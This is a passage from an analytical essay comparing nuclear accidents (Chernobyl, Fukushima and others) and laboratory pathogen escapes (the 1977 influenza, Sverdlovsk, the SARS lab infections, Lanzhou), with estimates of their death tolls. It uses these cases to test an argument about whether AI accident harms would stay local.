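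Most Western reactors stand inside a containment building, a thick airtight shell of steel and concrete. The RBMK had strong compartments around parts of its cooling system, but only an ordinary industrial hall above the cover plate. Without a full containment building, material from the core went straight into the open air, though such a building might not have survived explosions this violent.

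The Soviet delegation that explained the Chernobyl accident in Vienna in August 1986 blamed the operators for breaking rules. Western nuclear professionals endorsed much of this account while trying to reassure their own publics, according to a later article in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The IAEA's advisers also found it plausible at first but changed their minds in 1992. Some of the supposed violations broke no rule. For example, the operating instructions did not forbid running the reactor below 700 megawatts.

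Engineers at the Ignalina station in Lithuania had discovered the effect of the graphite in 1983. The RBMK's chief designer told the other stations about it and promised changes that he never made. The advisers added that a failed pump or a burst fuel tube could have started almost the same accident. The operators' decisions that night therefore better explain when and where an RBMK exploded than why one could explode.

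### From Pripyat to the Welsh hills

Iodine-131 and caesium-137 did most of the harm to the public. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so it is dangerous for a few weeks. Caesium-137 takes 30 years to lose half, and plants and animals absorb it in the meantime. According to *Sources and Effects of Ionizing Radiation* (2011), a review by UNSCEAR, the United Nations committee on radiation, the reactor released about 9 percent as much caesium-137 as all atmospheric nuclear weapons tests combined.

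The wind blew west and north at first and later in every direction, and rain brought the radioactive material down in patches. The Soviet authorities classed land as "contaminated" if it had more than 37,000 becquerels of caesium per square metre (one becquerel is one atomic decay per second). In Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, 150,000 square kilometres exceeded that threshold, and more than five million people lived there. Another 45,000 square kilometres elsewhere in Europe also exceeded it, and traces were detected in almost every country of the northern hemisphere. The Soviet authorities moved 115,000 people out in 1986, beginning with the town of Pripyat beside the station, and resettled another 220,000 later.

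Rain fell on North Wales, some 2,300 kilometres from Chernobyl, as the cloud passed, and caesium passed easily from the peaty upland soil into grass and then into sheep. The British government restricted about 9,800 farms with more than four million sheep across Wales, Cumbria, Scotland and Northern Ireland, according to the Food Standards Agency's *Post-Chernobyl monitoring and controls survey reports* (2018). Before a farmer could move sheep out of a restricted area, an inspector held a radiation monitor against each animal. Any that failed got a dye mark and had to wait three months. When the Food Standards Agency lifted the last controls in 2012, they still applied to 327 farms in Wales and eight in Cumbria.

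In Norway the controls lasted even longer. Liland (2022), of the country's radiation authority (DSA), reports that caesium levels in 1986 reached 40,000 becquerels per kilogram in lamb and 150,000 in reindeer. The Norwegian limit for most foods was 600, according to DSA's *Radioactivity in food and drink* (2021). For decades, farmers in the worst areas had to bring their sheep down from the hills each year and give them clean feed for several weeks before slaughter. Norway dropped the limits on 1 January 2025, according to *Radioaktivitet i norsk mat* (Komperød, Østmo and colleagues, 2026).

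These restrictions show how far the contamination travelled and how long it lasted, but they are a poor guide to how many people it harmed. Norwegian officials advise people to take in no more than 80,000 becquerels of caesium a year, a dose well below what everyone receives from natural sources. Half a kilogram of the most contaminated reindeer meat of 1986 would have contained that much. But at the British limit for sheep meat, 1,000 becquerels per kilogram, a person would have to eat 80 kilograms in a year to reach it. Komperød and colleagues estimate that the average Norwegian adult eats 55 kilograms of meat of all kinds a year. Both governments kept their controls well past the point where an ordinary diet carried much risk.

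### Thirty deaths, or tens of thousands

The explosion and its immediate aftermath killed two workers. Another 134 plant staff and emergency workers developed acute radiation sickness, and 28 of them died within four months. UNSCEAR found no case of radiation sickness among the public.

The clearest harm to the public was thyroid cancer in people who were children at the time. Iodine-131 fell on pasture, passed into cows' milk and concentrated in the thyroid glands of those who drank it. A few weeks without fresh milk would have prevented much of this harm. Poland quickly handed out protective iodine and several European countries withdrew milk from sale, but Soviet officials were slow to warn people, especially families with their own cows.

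By 2005, doctors had found more than 6,000 thyroid cancers among people in the affected regions who had been under 18 in 1986, and 15 of the patients had died. By 2015, the count had reached nearly 20,000. UNSCEAR's *Evaluation of Data on Thyroid Cancer* (2018) attributed roughly a quarter of these cases to the fallout, with wide uncertainty. Ageing and better screening probably account for most of the rest.

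Nobody can count the deaths from other cancers, because a tumour that Chernobyl caused looks like any other. Researchers have to calculate them instead. They measure radiation dose in sieverts, a unit that allows for biological harm. A hospital CT scan gives about 0.01 sieverts, and natural radiation gives about 0.0024 a year. Most projections assume that risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe level, so that

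projected deaths = people exposed × average dose × deaths per sievert.

Multiplying the first two terms gives the collective dose, in person-sieverts. The Chernobyl Forum (2005), which brought together the World Health Organization, seven other United Nations bodies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, published the best-known projection. It relied on 1996 work by the epidemiologist Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues and covered 600,000 people: the clean-up workers, the evacuees and residents of the most contaminated districts. Their average dose was 0.066 sieverts, which gave a projection of about 4,000 deaths. Including the rest of the contaminated areas raised it to 9,000.

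In 2006 Cardis and a larger team extended the calculation to 40 European countries. Their central estimate was 16,000 deaths by 2065, with a range from 6,700 to 38,000 (IARC, *The Cancer Burden from Chernobyl in Europe*, 2018). The physicist Lisbeth Gronlund added the doses outside Europe in *How Many Cancers Did Chernobyl Really Cause?* (2011) and estimated 27,000 deaths, with a range from 12,000 to 57,000. The anti-nuclear group WISE International reports an estimate by the radiation consultant Ian Fairlie of 40,000 deaths in Europe alone.

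The terms of the formula, set out in the table, show why these numbers differ. The first three collective doses were calculated by multiplying each group's size by its average dose, and dividing by those doses gives the risk per person-sievert in the same rows.

| People counted | Collective dose (person-sieverts) | Deaths per person-sievert | Projected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 most exposed | 40,000 | 0.10 | 4,000 |
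| 6 million, with all contaminated areas | 84,000 | 0.11 | 9,000 |
| 570 million in Europe | 285,000 | 0.06 | 16,000 |
| Worldwide | 465,000 | 0.06 | 27,000 |
| Europe, with a higher dose and risk | 400,000 | 0.10 | 40,000 |

Most of the rise from 4,000 to 27,000 comes from counting more people. Newspapers often give 4,000 as the total toll, which Gronlund rightly calls misleading because it leaves out nearly everyone who received a small dose. Using a different risk per sievert changes the result by a further factor of almost two. The lower value includes a reduction for doses received slowly and is close to the 5 percent per sievert that the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency cites from the International Commission on Radiological Protection. With the higher value, the projection for Europe by Cardis and colleagues would rise to nearly 30,000.

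Researchers disagree most about whether to include tiny doses when estimating the death toll. The average European received about 0.0005 sieverts from Chernobyl over 20 years, compared with at least 0.02 from natural sources. UNSCEAR refuses to project deaths from such doses because it considers the uncertainty unacceptable. It also notes that studies of adults had found no conclusive evidence of extra cancers at doses well below 0.1 sieverts.

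The evidence has since shifted somewhat towards counting them. In a 2023 *BMJ* study of about 310,000 nuclear workers, Richardson and colleagues found that cancer deaths rose with dose even below 0.1 sieverts. But those workers received far more radiation than a typical European did from Chernobyl, so the projections for Europe still depend on linear extrapolation below the range of the data.

Health statistics cannot settle the matter because the extra cancers would be too few to detect. IARC expects several hundred million cancers in Europe from other causes by 2065, compared with 25,000 from Chernobyl, plus 16,000 thyroid cancers that are mostly curable. Baverstock and Williams criticised the World Health Organization and the IAEA for sounding too reassuring twenty years after the accident, and warned that the attention to thyroid cancer had drawn researchers away from other possible effects.

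Some much higher estimates are less well supported. In a 2009 book, Alexey Yablokov and two colleagues estimated more than 200,000 cancer deaths, but Gronlund could not tell how they had combined their thousands of sources, so she set the figure aside. The most reasonable estimate is a toll in the thousands or low tens of thousands if risk remains proportional to dose at small doses, but the toll could be much lower if it does not.

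### Three other sites

The first very large nuclear accident happened on 29 September 1957, when nuclear power hardly existed. A tank of liquid waste exploded at Mayak, a secret plant in the Urals that made plutonium for Soviet bombs. People call it the Kyshtym disaster, after the nearest town that appeared on maps. The tank's cooling system had failed, the liquid dried out, and the remaining salts detonated with the force of at least 70 tonnes of TNT. About nine tenths of the radioactive material fell close to the tank. The wind carried the rest north-east in a strip some 300 kilometres long, where about 270,000 people lived. The authorities moved out more than 10,000 of them, many only after they had eaten contaminated food for months, and did not admit to the accident until 1989.

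Eleven days after the Mayak explosion, a British reactor that made plutonium for weapons caught fire at Windscale, and the government banned milk from about 500 square kilometres. Only a handful of reactors anywhere supplied electricity to the public at that time, so the danger came before widespread civilian use, as it had with the first bombs.

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a reactor core partly melted, but very little radioactive material escaped. On 28 March 1979 a pump failure caused the plant's second reactor to shut down. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and then stuck open, while a light in the control room made it appear closed. Cooling water drained out through the valve. The operators thought the system held too much water and cut back the emergency supply. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, and without enough water to cool it,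 about half of the core melted. Some of the melted core flowed to the bottom of the steel reactor vessel, which held. Hours later hydrogen burned inside the containment building, which also held.

The plant released a fair amount of xenon and krypton, which disperse without settling on land, but only about half a terabecquerel of iodine-131. Chernobyl released roughly three million times as much iodine-131. The two million people living nearest the plant received an average dose of about 0.00001 sieverts. More than 140,000 people left the area, although the governor had advised only pregnant women and small children to go.

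The accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island each wrecked a single reactor, so the number of reactors cannot explain why Chernobyl's effects reached so much farther. Three Mile Island's containment building explains much of the difference, but the accidents themselves also differed. Three Mile Island's fuel melted over hours, after the chain reaction had stopped, and its containment never had to withstand anything like the explosions at Chernobyl.

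Fukushima showed that containment can fail more slowly. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi station on Japan's Pacific coast, and less than an hour later a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded most of its emergency generators. Three of the six reactors had been running, and all three melted down within days. Their containments survived the earthquake but overheated and leaked after cooling failed, and hydrogen explosions wrecked several reactor buildings. One air-cooled generator at reactor 6 kept working, and staff used it to save reactors 5 and 6.

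The three reactors that melted down at Fukushima Daiichi shared a coastline and a low sea wall, and one tsunami disabled them all. Someone who treated the reactors as independent risks would have thought a triple meltdown almost impossible.

Fukushima released perhaps a tenth as much iodine-131 as Chernobyl and up to about a quarter as much caesium-137. Luckily, most of the radioactive material blew out over the Pacific. While the outcome was still in doubt, the chairman of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission, Shunsuke Kondo, prepared a worst-case scenario for the prime minister in which the government might have to move everyone within 170 kilometres of the plant and help people leave from as far away as Tokyo.

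About 160,000 people left their homes, and some died because of the move. More than 50 hospital patients and nursing-home residents died during or soon after a rushed evacuation. Officials in Fukushima Prefecture have since certified more than 2,300 "disaster-related" deaths, from causes such as interrupted medical care, exhaustion and suicide. The earthquake and tsunami alone would have led to some of these deaths, but neighbouring prefectures that the tsunami hit harder had far fewer such deaths.

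By comparison, the Japanese government has attributed one worker's death from lung cancer to radiation, and the United Nations committee has found no harm to residents' health that it could trace directly to radiation. In 2012, Ten Hoeve and Jacobson assumed that no dose of radiation is safe and projected about 130 cancer deaths worldwide, with a range from 15 to 1,100. The evacuation therefore probably killed more people than the radiation did. But staying would have exposed residents to higher doses, and in March 2011 nobody knew how much more radioactive material the reactors would release.

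The response to the Chernobyl accident did similar damage. The Chernobyl Forum's health experts found more depression, anxiety and unexplained illness in the affected population than in comparison groups, although they could not separate the effects of fear of radiation from those of the Soviet Union's collapse.

### Did the harm stay local?

In their first essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor see no straightforward reason to expect governments to neglect AI safety in order to get ahead of each other, because a country that regulates badly will suffer the accidents "primarily locally". They cite nuclear power as a precedent, pointing out that it had no arms race, unlike nuclear weapons. They argue that it provoked a powerful backlash in many countries because the reactors' safety impacts "were felt locally".

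Much of this argument fits the record. Everyone who died of radiation sickness after Chernobyl had been working at the site, and all 335,000 people who had to move lived in the Soviet Union. Doses fell steeply with distance. *Radiation exposure to the population of Europe following the Chernobyl accident* reports an average thyroid dose to one-year-olds of 750 milligrays in the Gomel region of Belarus, 75,000 times the dose of about 0.01 in Portugal. Three Mile Island barely affected even the people living nearby. The argument requires only that enough of the harm fall within the country to make its government careful.

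But Chernobyl's effects extended well beyond the Soviet Union. Nearly a quarter of the land above the contamination threshold lay outside its borders. By UNSCEAR's estimates, the public in the rest of Europe received a collective dose of about 130,000 person-sieverts in the first 20 years, slightly more than the 125,000 received in Belarus, Ukraine and the affected parts of Russia. If cancer risk is proportional to dose even at low doses, up to half of the projected deaths among the public will occur in countries that had no say in how the Soviet Union built its reactors.

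Chernobyl also harmed places that had not adopted nuclear power. Its fallout contaminated 23 percent of Belarus, which had no power reactor until 2020, and parts of Norway, which has never had one.

The Soviet case also weakens the claim about incentives. The Soviet Union suffered most of the damage from Chernobyl, yet its engineers had known about the fault in the control rods for three years and had not fixed it, apparently because they thought the dangerous conditions would never arise. A government can expect an accident to harm its own country and still do little to prevent it if the accident seems unlikely enough. Local harm therefore gives a country a stronger reason to be careful after a disaster than before one.

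The backlash spread much further than the injuries. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, and their last reactors closed in 1990. Germany shut eight reactors in 2011 because of Fukushima, even though the plant was about 9,000 kilometres away and only harmless traces of fallout reached Germany. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) records an industry saying that "an accident anywhere is an accident everywhere". This shared risk gave companies a reason to care about each other's safety, and in 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators to inspect one another's plants. The backlash therefore imposed some discipline, as Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, but locally felt harm cannot explain why Germans reacted so strongly to an accident in Japan.

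They may also overstate how much the backlash contributed to nuclear power's decline. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and many of those cancellations came before Three Mile Island. *New Nuclear Responsibility*, by Pendleton, Levite and Dalton, lists construction delays and cost overruns alongside safety and waste among the problems that have repeatedly crushed hopes for the industry. Public fear added to the delays and costs, so its effect is difficult to separate from theirs.

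Reactor accidents have spread fallout across a continent, but nothing suggests that one could starve billions of people, as a nuclear war might. A wrecked reactor contains a limited amount of radioactive material, which thins out as it travels and decays with time, whereas a virus that escapes from a laboratory can multiply in every person it infects.

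## Pathogen escapes from laboratories

In May 1977 an influenza virus that had disappeared twenty years earlier began to spread among schoolchildren in north-east China. Chinese scientists isolated it in Tientsin, Liaoning and Jilin at almost the same time. The Soviet Union was the first country to report it to the World Health Organization (WHO), so people called it the Russian flu. By February 1978 it had reached Singapore, Britain and the United States. At the US Air Force Academy in Colorado, 76 percent of the cadets (3,280) fell ill within nine days, and the academy suspended all training.

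The virus was H1N1, an influenza subtype that had circulated from 1918 until another subtype replaced it in 1957. Most people who fell ill in 1977 were 26 or younger, because older people had caught H1N1 in earlier decades and were still largely immune. By 2010, scientists widely accepted that the virus came from a laboratory, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026). If that is right, this is the only undisputed case of research or vaccine work starting a pandemic.

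### A strain with decades of evolution missing

Influenza viruses make many errors when they copy their genes, so a strain that spreads among people or animals for 27 years would normally collect hundreds of mutations. In 1978 researchers found that the 1977 H1N1 virus was nearly identical to one from 1950. Rozo and Gronvall (2015), in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, compared more strains by their haemagglutinin, the surface protein that the "H" in H1N1 stands for. The closest relatives came from Albany, New York, in 1948 and 1950, Rome in 1949 and Fort Leonard Wood, Missouri, in 1951. Rozo and Gronvall put the match at 98.4 percent, but they also count only four differences among 566 amino acids, which would make it 99.3 percent. Either figure is far too high for a virus that had been spreading since about 1950.

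Some scientists looked for a natural explanation, suggesting that the virus might have survived in an animal in which it hardly changed, or in ice. In 2006 a team reported finding H1N1 in meltwater from Siberian lakes, where migrating birds might have left it. Two years later another researcher showed that the meltwater strain had itself come from a laboratory.

A close genetic match with a decades-old strain is strong evidence that a virus came from storage, but such a match may have misled investigators at least once. In 1995 Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a disease that mosquitoes carry between horses and people, infected at least 100,000 people in Venezuela and Colombia and killed about 300. The virus matched a 1963 strain that Venezuelan laboratories used in diagnostic tests, and one preparation had contained live virus, so many investigators blamed a laboratory. But between 2000 and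 2003 almost the same virus caused new outbreaks far from any laboratory that handled it. It had hardly changed in five years in the wild, nobody could explain why, and the investigators reconsidered. Scientists have sampled human influenza much more thoroughly than this virus, and they know of no influenza strain that remained nearly unchanged for decades without being frozen.

Newer evidence, which does not depend on the match, comes from the kinds of mutations a virus accumulates. Some mutations change a virus's proteins and others do not. In nature, selection removes many of the changes that harm the virus. A virus growing in a dish or a laboratory animal faces different pressures, so the balance between the two kinds of mutation shifts. In *Dynamics of natural selection preceding human viral epidemics and pandemics*, Havens, Kosakovsky Pond and colleagues (2026) looked for such a shift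 just before several outbreaks began. They checked the method on viruses known to have been grown in laboratories. They found no shift before the outbreaks of Ebola, Marburg, mpox and the 2009 influenza, and one in the first SARS virus that they attribute to an intermediate animal host. The 1977 influenza had a shift like that of laboratory-grown viruses.

James Lloyd-Smith, a disease ecologist who was not involved in the research, told The New York Times (2026) that the method "isn't a magic wand", because researchers' samples always cover only part of a virus's history. But its result agrees with the older evidence, which it could easily have contradicted.

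### Laboratory accident, weapon or vaccine

The H1N1 virus's genes cannot show how it escaped. WHO ruled out a laboratory accident in January 1978, after Soviet and Chinese scientists said that their laboratories had never kept H1N1 or had not worked with it for a long time. WHO had little other evidence, and the people it asked had strong reasons to deny an accident. According to Pielke's *The Original Pandemic Lab Leak Debate*, WHO suggested in 1979 that the virus might have come from chickens. Western scientists mostly avoided the subject because they wanted to keep working with Soviet and Chinese colleagues.

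A deliberate attack is the least likely explanation, although the Soviet Union had a huge secret weapons programme and the virus mainly infected people of military age. The programme seems to have used influenza mostly as a cover story for work on plague and other agents, and an attacker would gain little from a mild disease that soon spread in the attacker's own country.

There is more evidence for a failed vaccine. In January and February 1976, an H1N1 swine influenza infected 230 soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one. President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, and interest in H1N1 revived elsewhere. *A Self-Fulfilling Prophecy Pandemic* (Burke and Schleunes, 2024) begins its account of the 1977 epidemic with these events. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* recounts that in April 1976 WHO's experts urged extreme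 caution with live vaccines made from the Fort Dix strain, because they had heard that several investigators outside Western Europe were planning them.

A live vaccine contains a weakened virus, often one that multiplies poorly at higher temperatures. Many of the viruses that doctors collected in 1977 had this weakness, which was rarer in strains from 1950. Soviet researchers had given live influenza vaccines to almost 40,000 children between 1962 and 1973, and an institute in Peking had also run trials. In 1977, a plant in Odessa was mass-producing a live H1N1 vaccine. Scientists might have revived an old strain to make such a vaccine and failed to weaken it enough. They might instead have infected volunteers with the strain to test whether a vaccine worked. The virologist Peter Palese wrote in 2004 that a leading Chinese colleague, Chi-Ming Chu, had told him of trials in the Far East that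 exposed several thousand military recruits to live H1N1. Palese acknowledged that he had no hard evidence.

Rozo and Gronvall favour the vaccine explanation partly because nearly identical viruses appeared in three parts of China at once, which a single laboratory accident would not easily produce. However, *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* reports that genetic differences among the first samples suggest the virus got out about a year before anyone detected it. This weakens their argument, because in a year a mild influenza could have spread far from one laboratory without attracting attention, and it could have started outside China.

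The evidence that the virus came out of storage is very strong. Someone most likely thawed it for vaccine work, given the temperature-sensitive samples, the timing and the new genetic results, but nobody has produced a record of a trial, production batch or infected technician that would confirm this.

Opponents of experiments that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them often cite the 1977 flu outbreak as proof that a laboratory accident can cause a pandemic. Rozo and Gronvall reply that a botched vaccine trial is different from a laboratory accident, and that laboratories in 1977 lacked modern protective equipment and rules. They have a point about the chance of another such accident. But a single research programme could have released the virus in any of these ways, and it would have spread just as far.

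### How many people died

Some accounts say the 1977 influenza killed 700,000 people worldwide, but there is reason to distrust that number. It comes from a review article that also wrongly described the virus as identical to the one that caused the Spanish flu of 1918. The 1977 virus descended from the 1918 virus after three decades of change.

A much lower estimate has a clearer origin. Rozo and Gronvall give a death rate of about 5 per 100,000 people, compared with 6 in a typical influenza season. They took it from Peter Doshi's 2008 study of recorded influenza deaths in the United States, so it describes one rich country. About 4.3 billion people were alive at the time. If the American rate had applied to all of them,

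4.3 billion × 5 / 100,000 = 215,000 deaths.

A total of 700,000 deaths would mean a rate of about 16 per 100,000, three times the American rate. That is not impossible, because influenza kills a larger share of the people who catch it where medical care is poor. But another subtype, H3N2, circulated in the same winters and was usually more dangerous to old people. Death certificates rarely recorded which subtype a patient had, so even the American rate probably includes many deaths that H1N1 did not cause.

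Other records also suggest a low death toll. American influenza deaths fell in the winter of 1978–79, when H1N1 was dominant, according to *Determinants of Influenza Mortality Trends*. *Trends in Excess Winter Mortality (EWM) from 1900/01 to 2019/20* finds few extra winter deaths in those years and attributes this to immunity that people had acquired from similar strains between 1947 and 1956. For comparison, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that the 2009 influenza pandemic caused between 105,700 and 395,600 respiratory deaths in its first year.

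The virus probably killed tens of thousands or low hundreds of thousands of people in its first two winters, but no one has the data to narrow that range much further. Any such figure also excludes later deaths, and Palese noted in 2004 that the virus's descendants had been infecting people ever since.

### Escapes that stopped

Most known escapes, including some of very dangerous pathogens, ended within weeks or months. A military plant in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city in the Urals, made anthrax spores for weapons. In early April 1979, workers there removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent, and nobody replaced it. The machinery ran for several hours and blew spores over a ceramics factory and nearby streets.

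Most of the victims lived or worked within four kilometres of the plant, though animals fell ill up to 60 kilometres away. Soviet reports listed 96 cases and 66 deaths. Witnesses spoke of about 105 deaths, and the true number is unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most hospital records. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident thirteen years later. Some people fell ill more than a month after breathing in the spores, but they infected nobody else because anthrax does not spread from person to person. The last case came about six weeks after the release.

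Smallpox spreads between people, and it killed about a third of those who caught its main form. In August 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school, fell ill with it, ten months after the world's last natural case. She worked on the floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. An official inquiry suspected that the virus had reached her through a ventilation duct, but a court was not convinced, and nobody has established the route. Parker died in September. Her mother caught the disease from her and survived. Health officials traced, vaccinated and isolated several hundred contacts, and there were no more cases. It helped that the vaccine works even a few days after exposure and that smallpox causes an unmistakable rash.

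The laboratory escapes of SARS are a better test because there was no vaccine. The SARS coronavirus had killed almost 800 people before health workers stopped its spread in July 2003. Over the next nine months, laboratory accidents in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing infected six people with the virus. All three places had high-containment laboratories, which are those at biosafety level 3 or 4, the two highest levels. These laboratories filter outgoing air and keep the pressure low so that air flows inwards.

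In August 2003, a student in Singapore who was working with West Nile virus caught SARS from samples that he did not know contained it. The laboratory kept poor records, had faulty equipment and had barely trained him. None of his 84 known contacts fell ill. In Taipei that December, Lieutenant-Colonel Chan Jiacong found a leaking bag of waste in a level 4 laboratory. He was hurrying to catch a flight, so he cleaned up without proper disinfection or protective clothing. He caught SARS, then flew to a conference in Singapore. The authorities quarantined 74 to 95 people, depending on the report, and nobody else became ill.

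The escapes in Beijing did more harm. Two students at the National Institute of Virology caught SARS in February 2004, apparently because one of them had not properly killed the virus in a sample. A third student, who did not work with SARS, fell ill in March and travelled home by train. Her mother caught the virus while caring for her and died. A nurse who treated the student also caught it and infected five more people. A fourth researcher fell ill in April, bringing the total to eleven cases, seven of them outside the laboratory. Officials ended the outbreak by quarantining at least 747 people. The quarantine worked partly because people with SARS rarely spread it before they had symptoms.

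The remaining two escapes mainly involved animal diseases. At Pirbright, in southern England, a vaccine company and a government institute shared a site and a drain that people there had long known was damaged. In July 2007 the drain leaked foot-and-mouth virus into the soil, and floods brought it to the surface. Lorries from a building project then probably carried contaminated mud to nearby farms. The virus infected 278 animals on eight premises. The government banned the movement of livestock and slaughtered 1,578 animals, at a total cost of about £200 million.

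The government declared the outbreak over too early because inspectors had missed one infected farm, and the disease reappeared in September. The outbreak was still small compared with the one in 2001, which did not come from a laboratory and cost the British economy about $16 billion. Dealers in 2001 had moved infected sheep through markets across the country before anyone noticed, whereas in 2007 there were few animals around Pirbright and vets recognised the disease within weeks.

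At Lanzhou in western China, a factory that made brucellosis vaccine for livestock used expired disinfectant to clean its waste gas in July and August 2019. The gas carried *Brucella* bacteria over a veterinary research institute and the surrounding districts. By November 2020 officials had tested 68,571 people and found 10,528 positive. People almost never catch *Brucella* from each other, so nearly all the infections came from breathing the contaminated air. Officials reported no deaths, though brucellosis can cause fever and joint pain for months. The authorities revoked the factory's licence. The encephalitis epidemic reviewed by Dhawan and colleagues had ten times as many cases, and the 1977 influenza infected millions, although they call Lanzhou the largest outbreak ever to come from a laboratory.

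### Seventy known escapes and an unknown number of others

Dhawan and colleagues list 70 reported escapes between 1901 and 2024. Of these, 56 (80 percent) made people in the community ill and 29 (41 percent) caused deaths. The list overstates the share of escapes that reach the public, because an escape is much more likely to be reported if it makes people outside the laboratory ill. A technician who catches an infection, recovers and infects nobody may never tell the employer.

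*Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) cites a broader search that counted 309 laboratory infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021, of which eight, or less than 3 percent, were fatal. That share is about one-fifteenth of the share in the shorter list because the longer list includes more of the small accidents.

Even the longer lists of escapes are far from complete, because few laboratories have to report accidents and most have reasons not to. In 1949 two researchers sent questionnaires to about 5,000 American laboratories and learned of 1,342 infections, 39 of them fatal. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 71 events, drawn from journals, newspapers and documents that campaigners had obtained from the American government. A 2019 review of the medical literature had found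 only three of them. Most of the 71 happened in the United States, probably because its records are easier to obtain. The list also wrongly classifies smallpox as a bacterium and wrongly places Singapore in the United States.

Because escapes are under-reported, the true number must be higher than 70, perhaps many times higher, and the typical escape is milder than the list suggests. Some of the worst escapes may also have been kept secret. In 1971 a Soviet weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea started a smallpox outbreak that killed three people, and the public did not learn of it for 31 years.

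Dhawan and colleagues chose seven escapes for closer study, all of which other researchers had already investigated in detail: Sverdlovsk, the SARS escapes, Pirbright, Lanzhou, the 1977 influenza, the Venezuelan epidemic and a 1955 polio vaccine from Cutter Laboratories in California. The Cutter vaccine still contained live virus, which paralysed 164 people and killed ten. Dhawan's team looked for features that the outbreaks shared, such as an unusual strain, an odd location, earlier safety problems and official delay. Each outbreak had between 13 and 19 of these features.

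This was a sensible way to find well-documented cases, but it makes the features hard to use as a test. The seven outbreaks are famous partly because something about them looked strange, so a review of them was bound to find unusual features. Dhawan and colleagues also did not examine natural outbreaks for comparison, and governments are slow and misleading about those too. The paper presents its criteria as a way to raise questions about an outbreak and says that they cannot establish where it began.

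The most important case of unknown origin is COVID-19, which has killed more than 25 million people. In 2025 WHO's expert group on new pathogens judged that spread from animals was the best-supported explanation for SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes it. The group could not exclude a laboratory accident, because it had not received all the information it requested. In February 2026 experts working for WHO again favoured an origin in bats, by way of animals sold at a market in Wuhan, according to The New York Times. But the CIA said in January 2025, with low confidence, that a laboratory origin was more likely, and a year later Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, called a laboratory origin "certain". Havens and colleagues found no sign that SARS-CoV-2 had grown in a laboratory for long, but their method would probably not detect an accident with a freshly collected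 bat virus. UC San Diego's *Recent Pandemic Viruses Jumped to Humans Without Prior Adaptation* discloses that four of the researchers have received fees for consulting or testimony about the virus. Nobody has identified an infected market animal that started the outbreak, or shown that any laboratory had the virus beforehand.

### Why one escape went around the world

| Escape | Spread between people | Known infections | Deaths |
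|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza, 1977 | Easy | Millions | Unknown, perhaps 100,000 or more |
| Anthrax, Sverdlovsk | None | 96 | At least 66 |
| Smallpox, Birmingham | Yes, with close contact | 2 | 1 |
| SARS, six laboratory infections | Yes, mostly from visibly ill patients | 13 | 1 |
| Foot-and-mouth, Pirbright | None, but easy between animals | 278 animals | 1,578 animals slaughtered |
| *Brucella*, Lanzhou | Almost none | 10,528 | 0 |

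The size of the initial release explains little about how far these outbreaks spread. In one afternoon, the Sverdlovsk plant released enough anthrax to kill dozens of people, and the Lanzhou factory leaked for weeks, but the 1977 influenza pandemic could have begun with one infected technician.

Epidemiologists measure contagion with the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each patient infects. It depends on the pathogen and on how many people are immune:

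R = R₀ × share of people who can still catch the disease,

where R₀ is the value when nobody is immune and nobody takes precautions. If R is below 1, a single infection leads on average to 1 / (1 − R) cases in total, counting the first. That is two cases when R is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. If R is above 1, the outbreak can keep growing until immunity or precautions bring it down. For anthrax and *Brucella*, R is close to zero, so an escape infects the people it reaches directly and hardly anyone else.

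A contagious pathogen does not always spread. Early in the 2003 epidemic, SARS patients infected about three others on average, but most infected nobody and a few infected many. Of the six people who caught SARS in laboratories, five infected no one, and quarantine stopped the chain of infections that began with the sixth. The same quarantine would have come too late for many of the contacts if patients had spread the disease before they felt ill.

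Immunity explains both how far the 1977 influenza spread and why it killed relatively few people. Nearly half of the people alive had been born since H1N1 disappeared, and so had no immunity to it. These young people spent their days together in schools and barracks, where R, the average number of people each patient infects, was much higher than if they had mixed evenly with immune people. With even mixing, an R of 2 in a population with no immunity would have fallen to about 1, and the virus might have struggled to spread. The old, who are usually the most likely to die of influenza, had the most protection. If the same laboratory had thawed a strain to which nobody alive had been exposed, the escape could have been among the worst disasters of the century.

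The H2N2 influenza that replaced H1N1 in 1957 could now cause a pandemic if it escaped from a laboratory. It disappeared in 1968, and people born since then have no immunity to it. In 2004 and 2005, the organisers of a routine quality test mistakenly sent live H2N2 to 2,750 laboratories in the United States and 3,747 elsewhere, by Manheim and Lewis's count. When health agencies noticed, they told the laboratories to destroy the samples, and nobody is known to have caught the virus. For some months, an accident at any of these laboratories could have started a pandemic, and many of them did not know they had the virus. More than four fifths of the world's population is now too young to have been exposed to H2N2, compared with roughly two thirds in 2005, so the virus would spread further if it escaped today, even from a single laboratory.

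The number of laboratories affects how often something escapes, just as the number of reactors affects how often one melts down. Nobody knows the exact number of laboratories. Garbuglia and colleagues cite a survey that found 3,515 laboratories at biosafety level 3, in 149 countries, and 110 at level 4. Another survey found 69 at level 4, and WHO counted 43. These totals leave out the Lanzhou factory and any vaccine trial that may have started the 1977 epidemic, and they don't measure how far an escape would spread. A thousand laboratories that study anthrax would probably have more accidents than one that keeps H2N2 in a freezer, but only an escape of H2N2 could start a pandemic.

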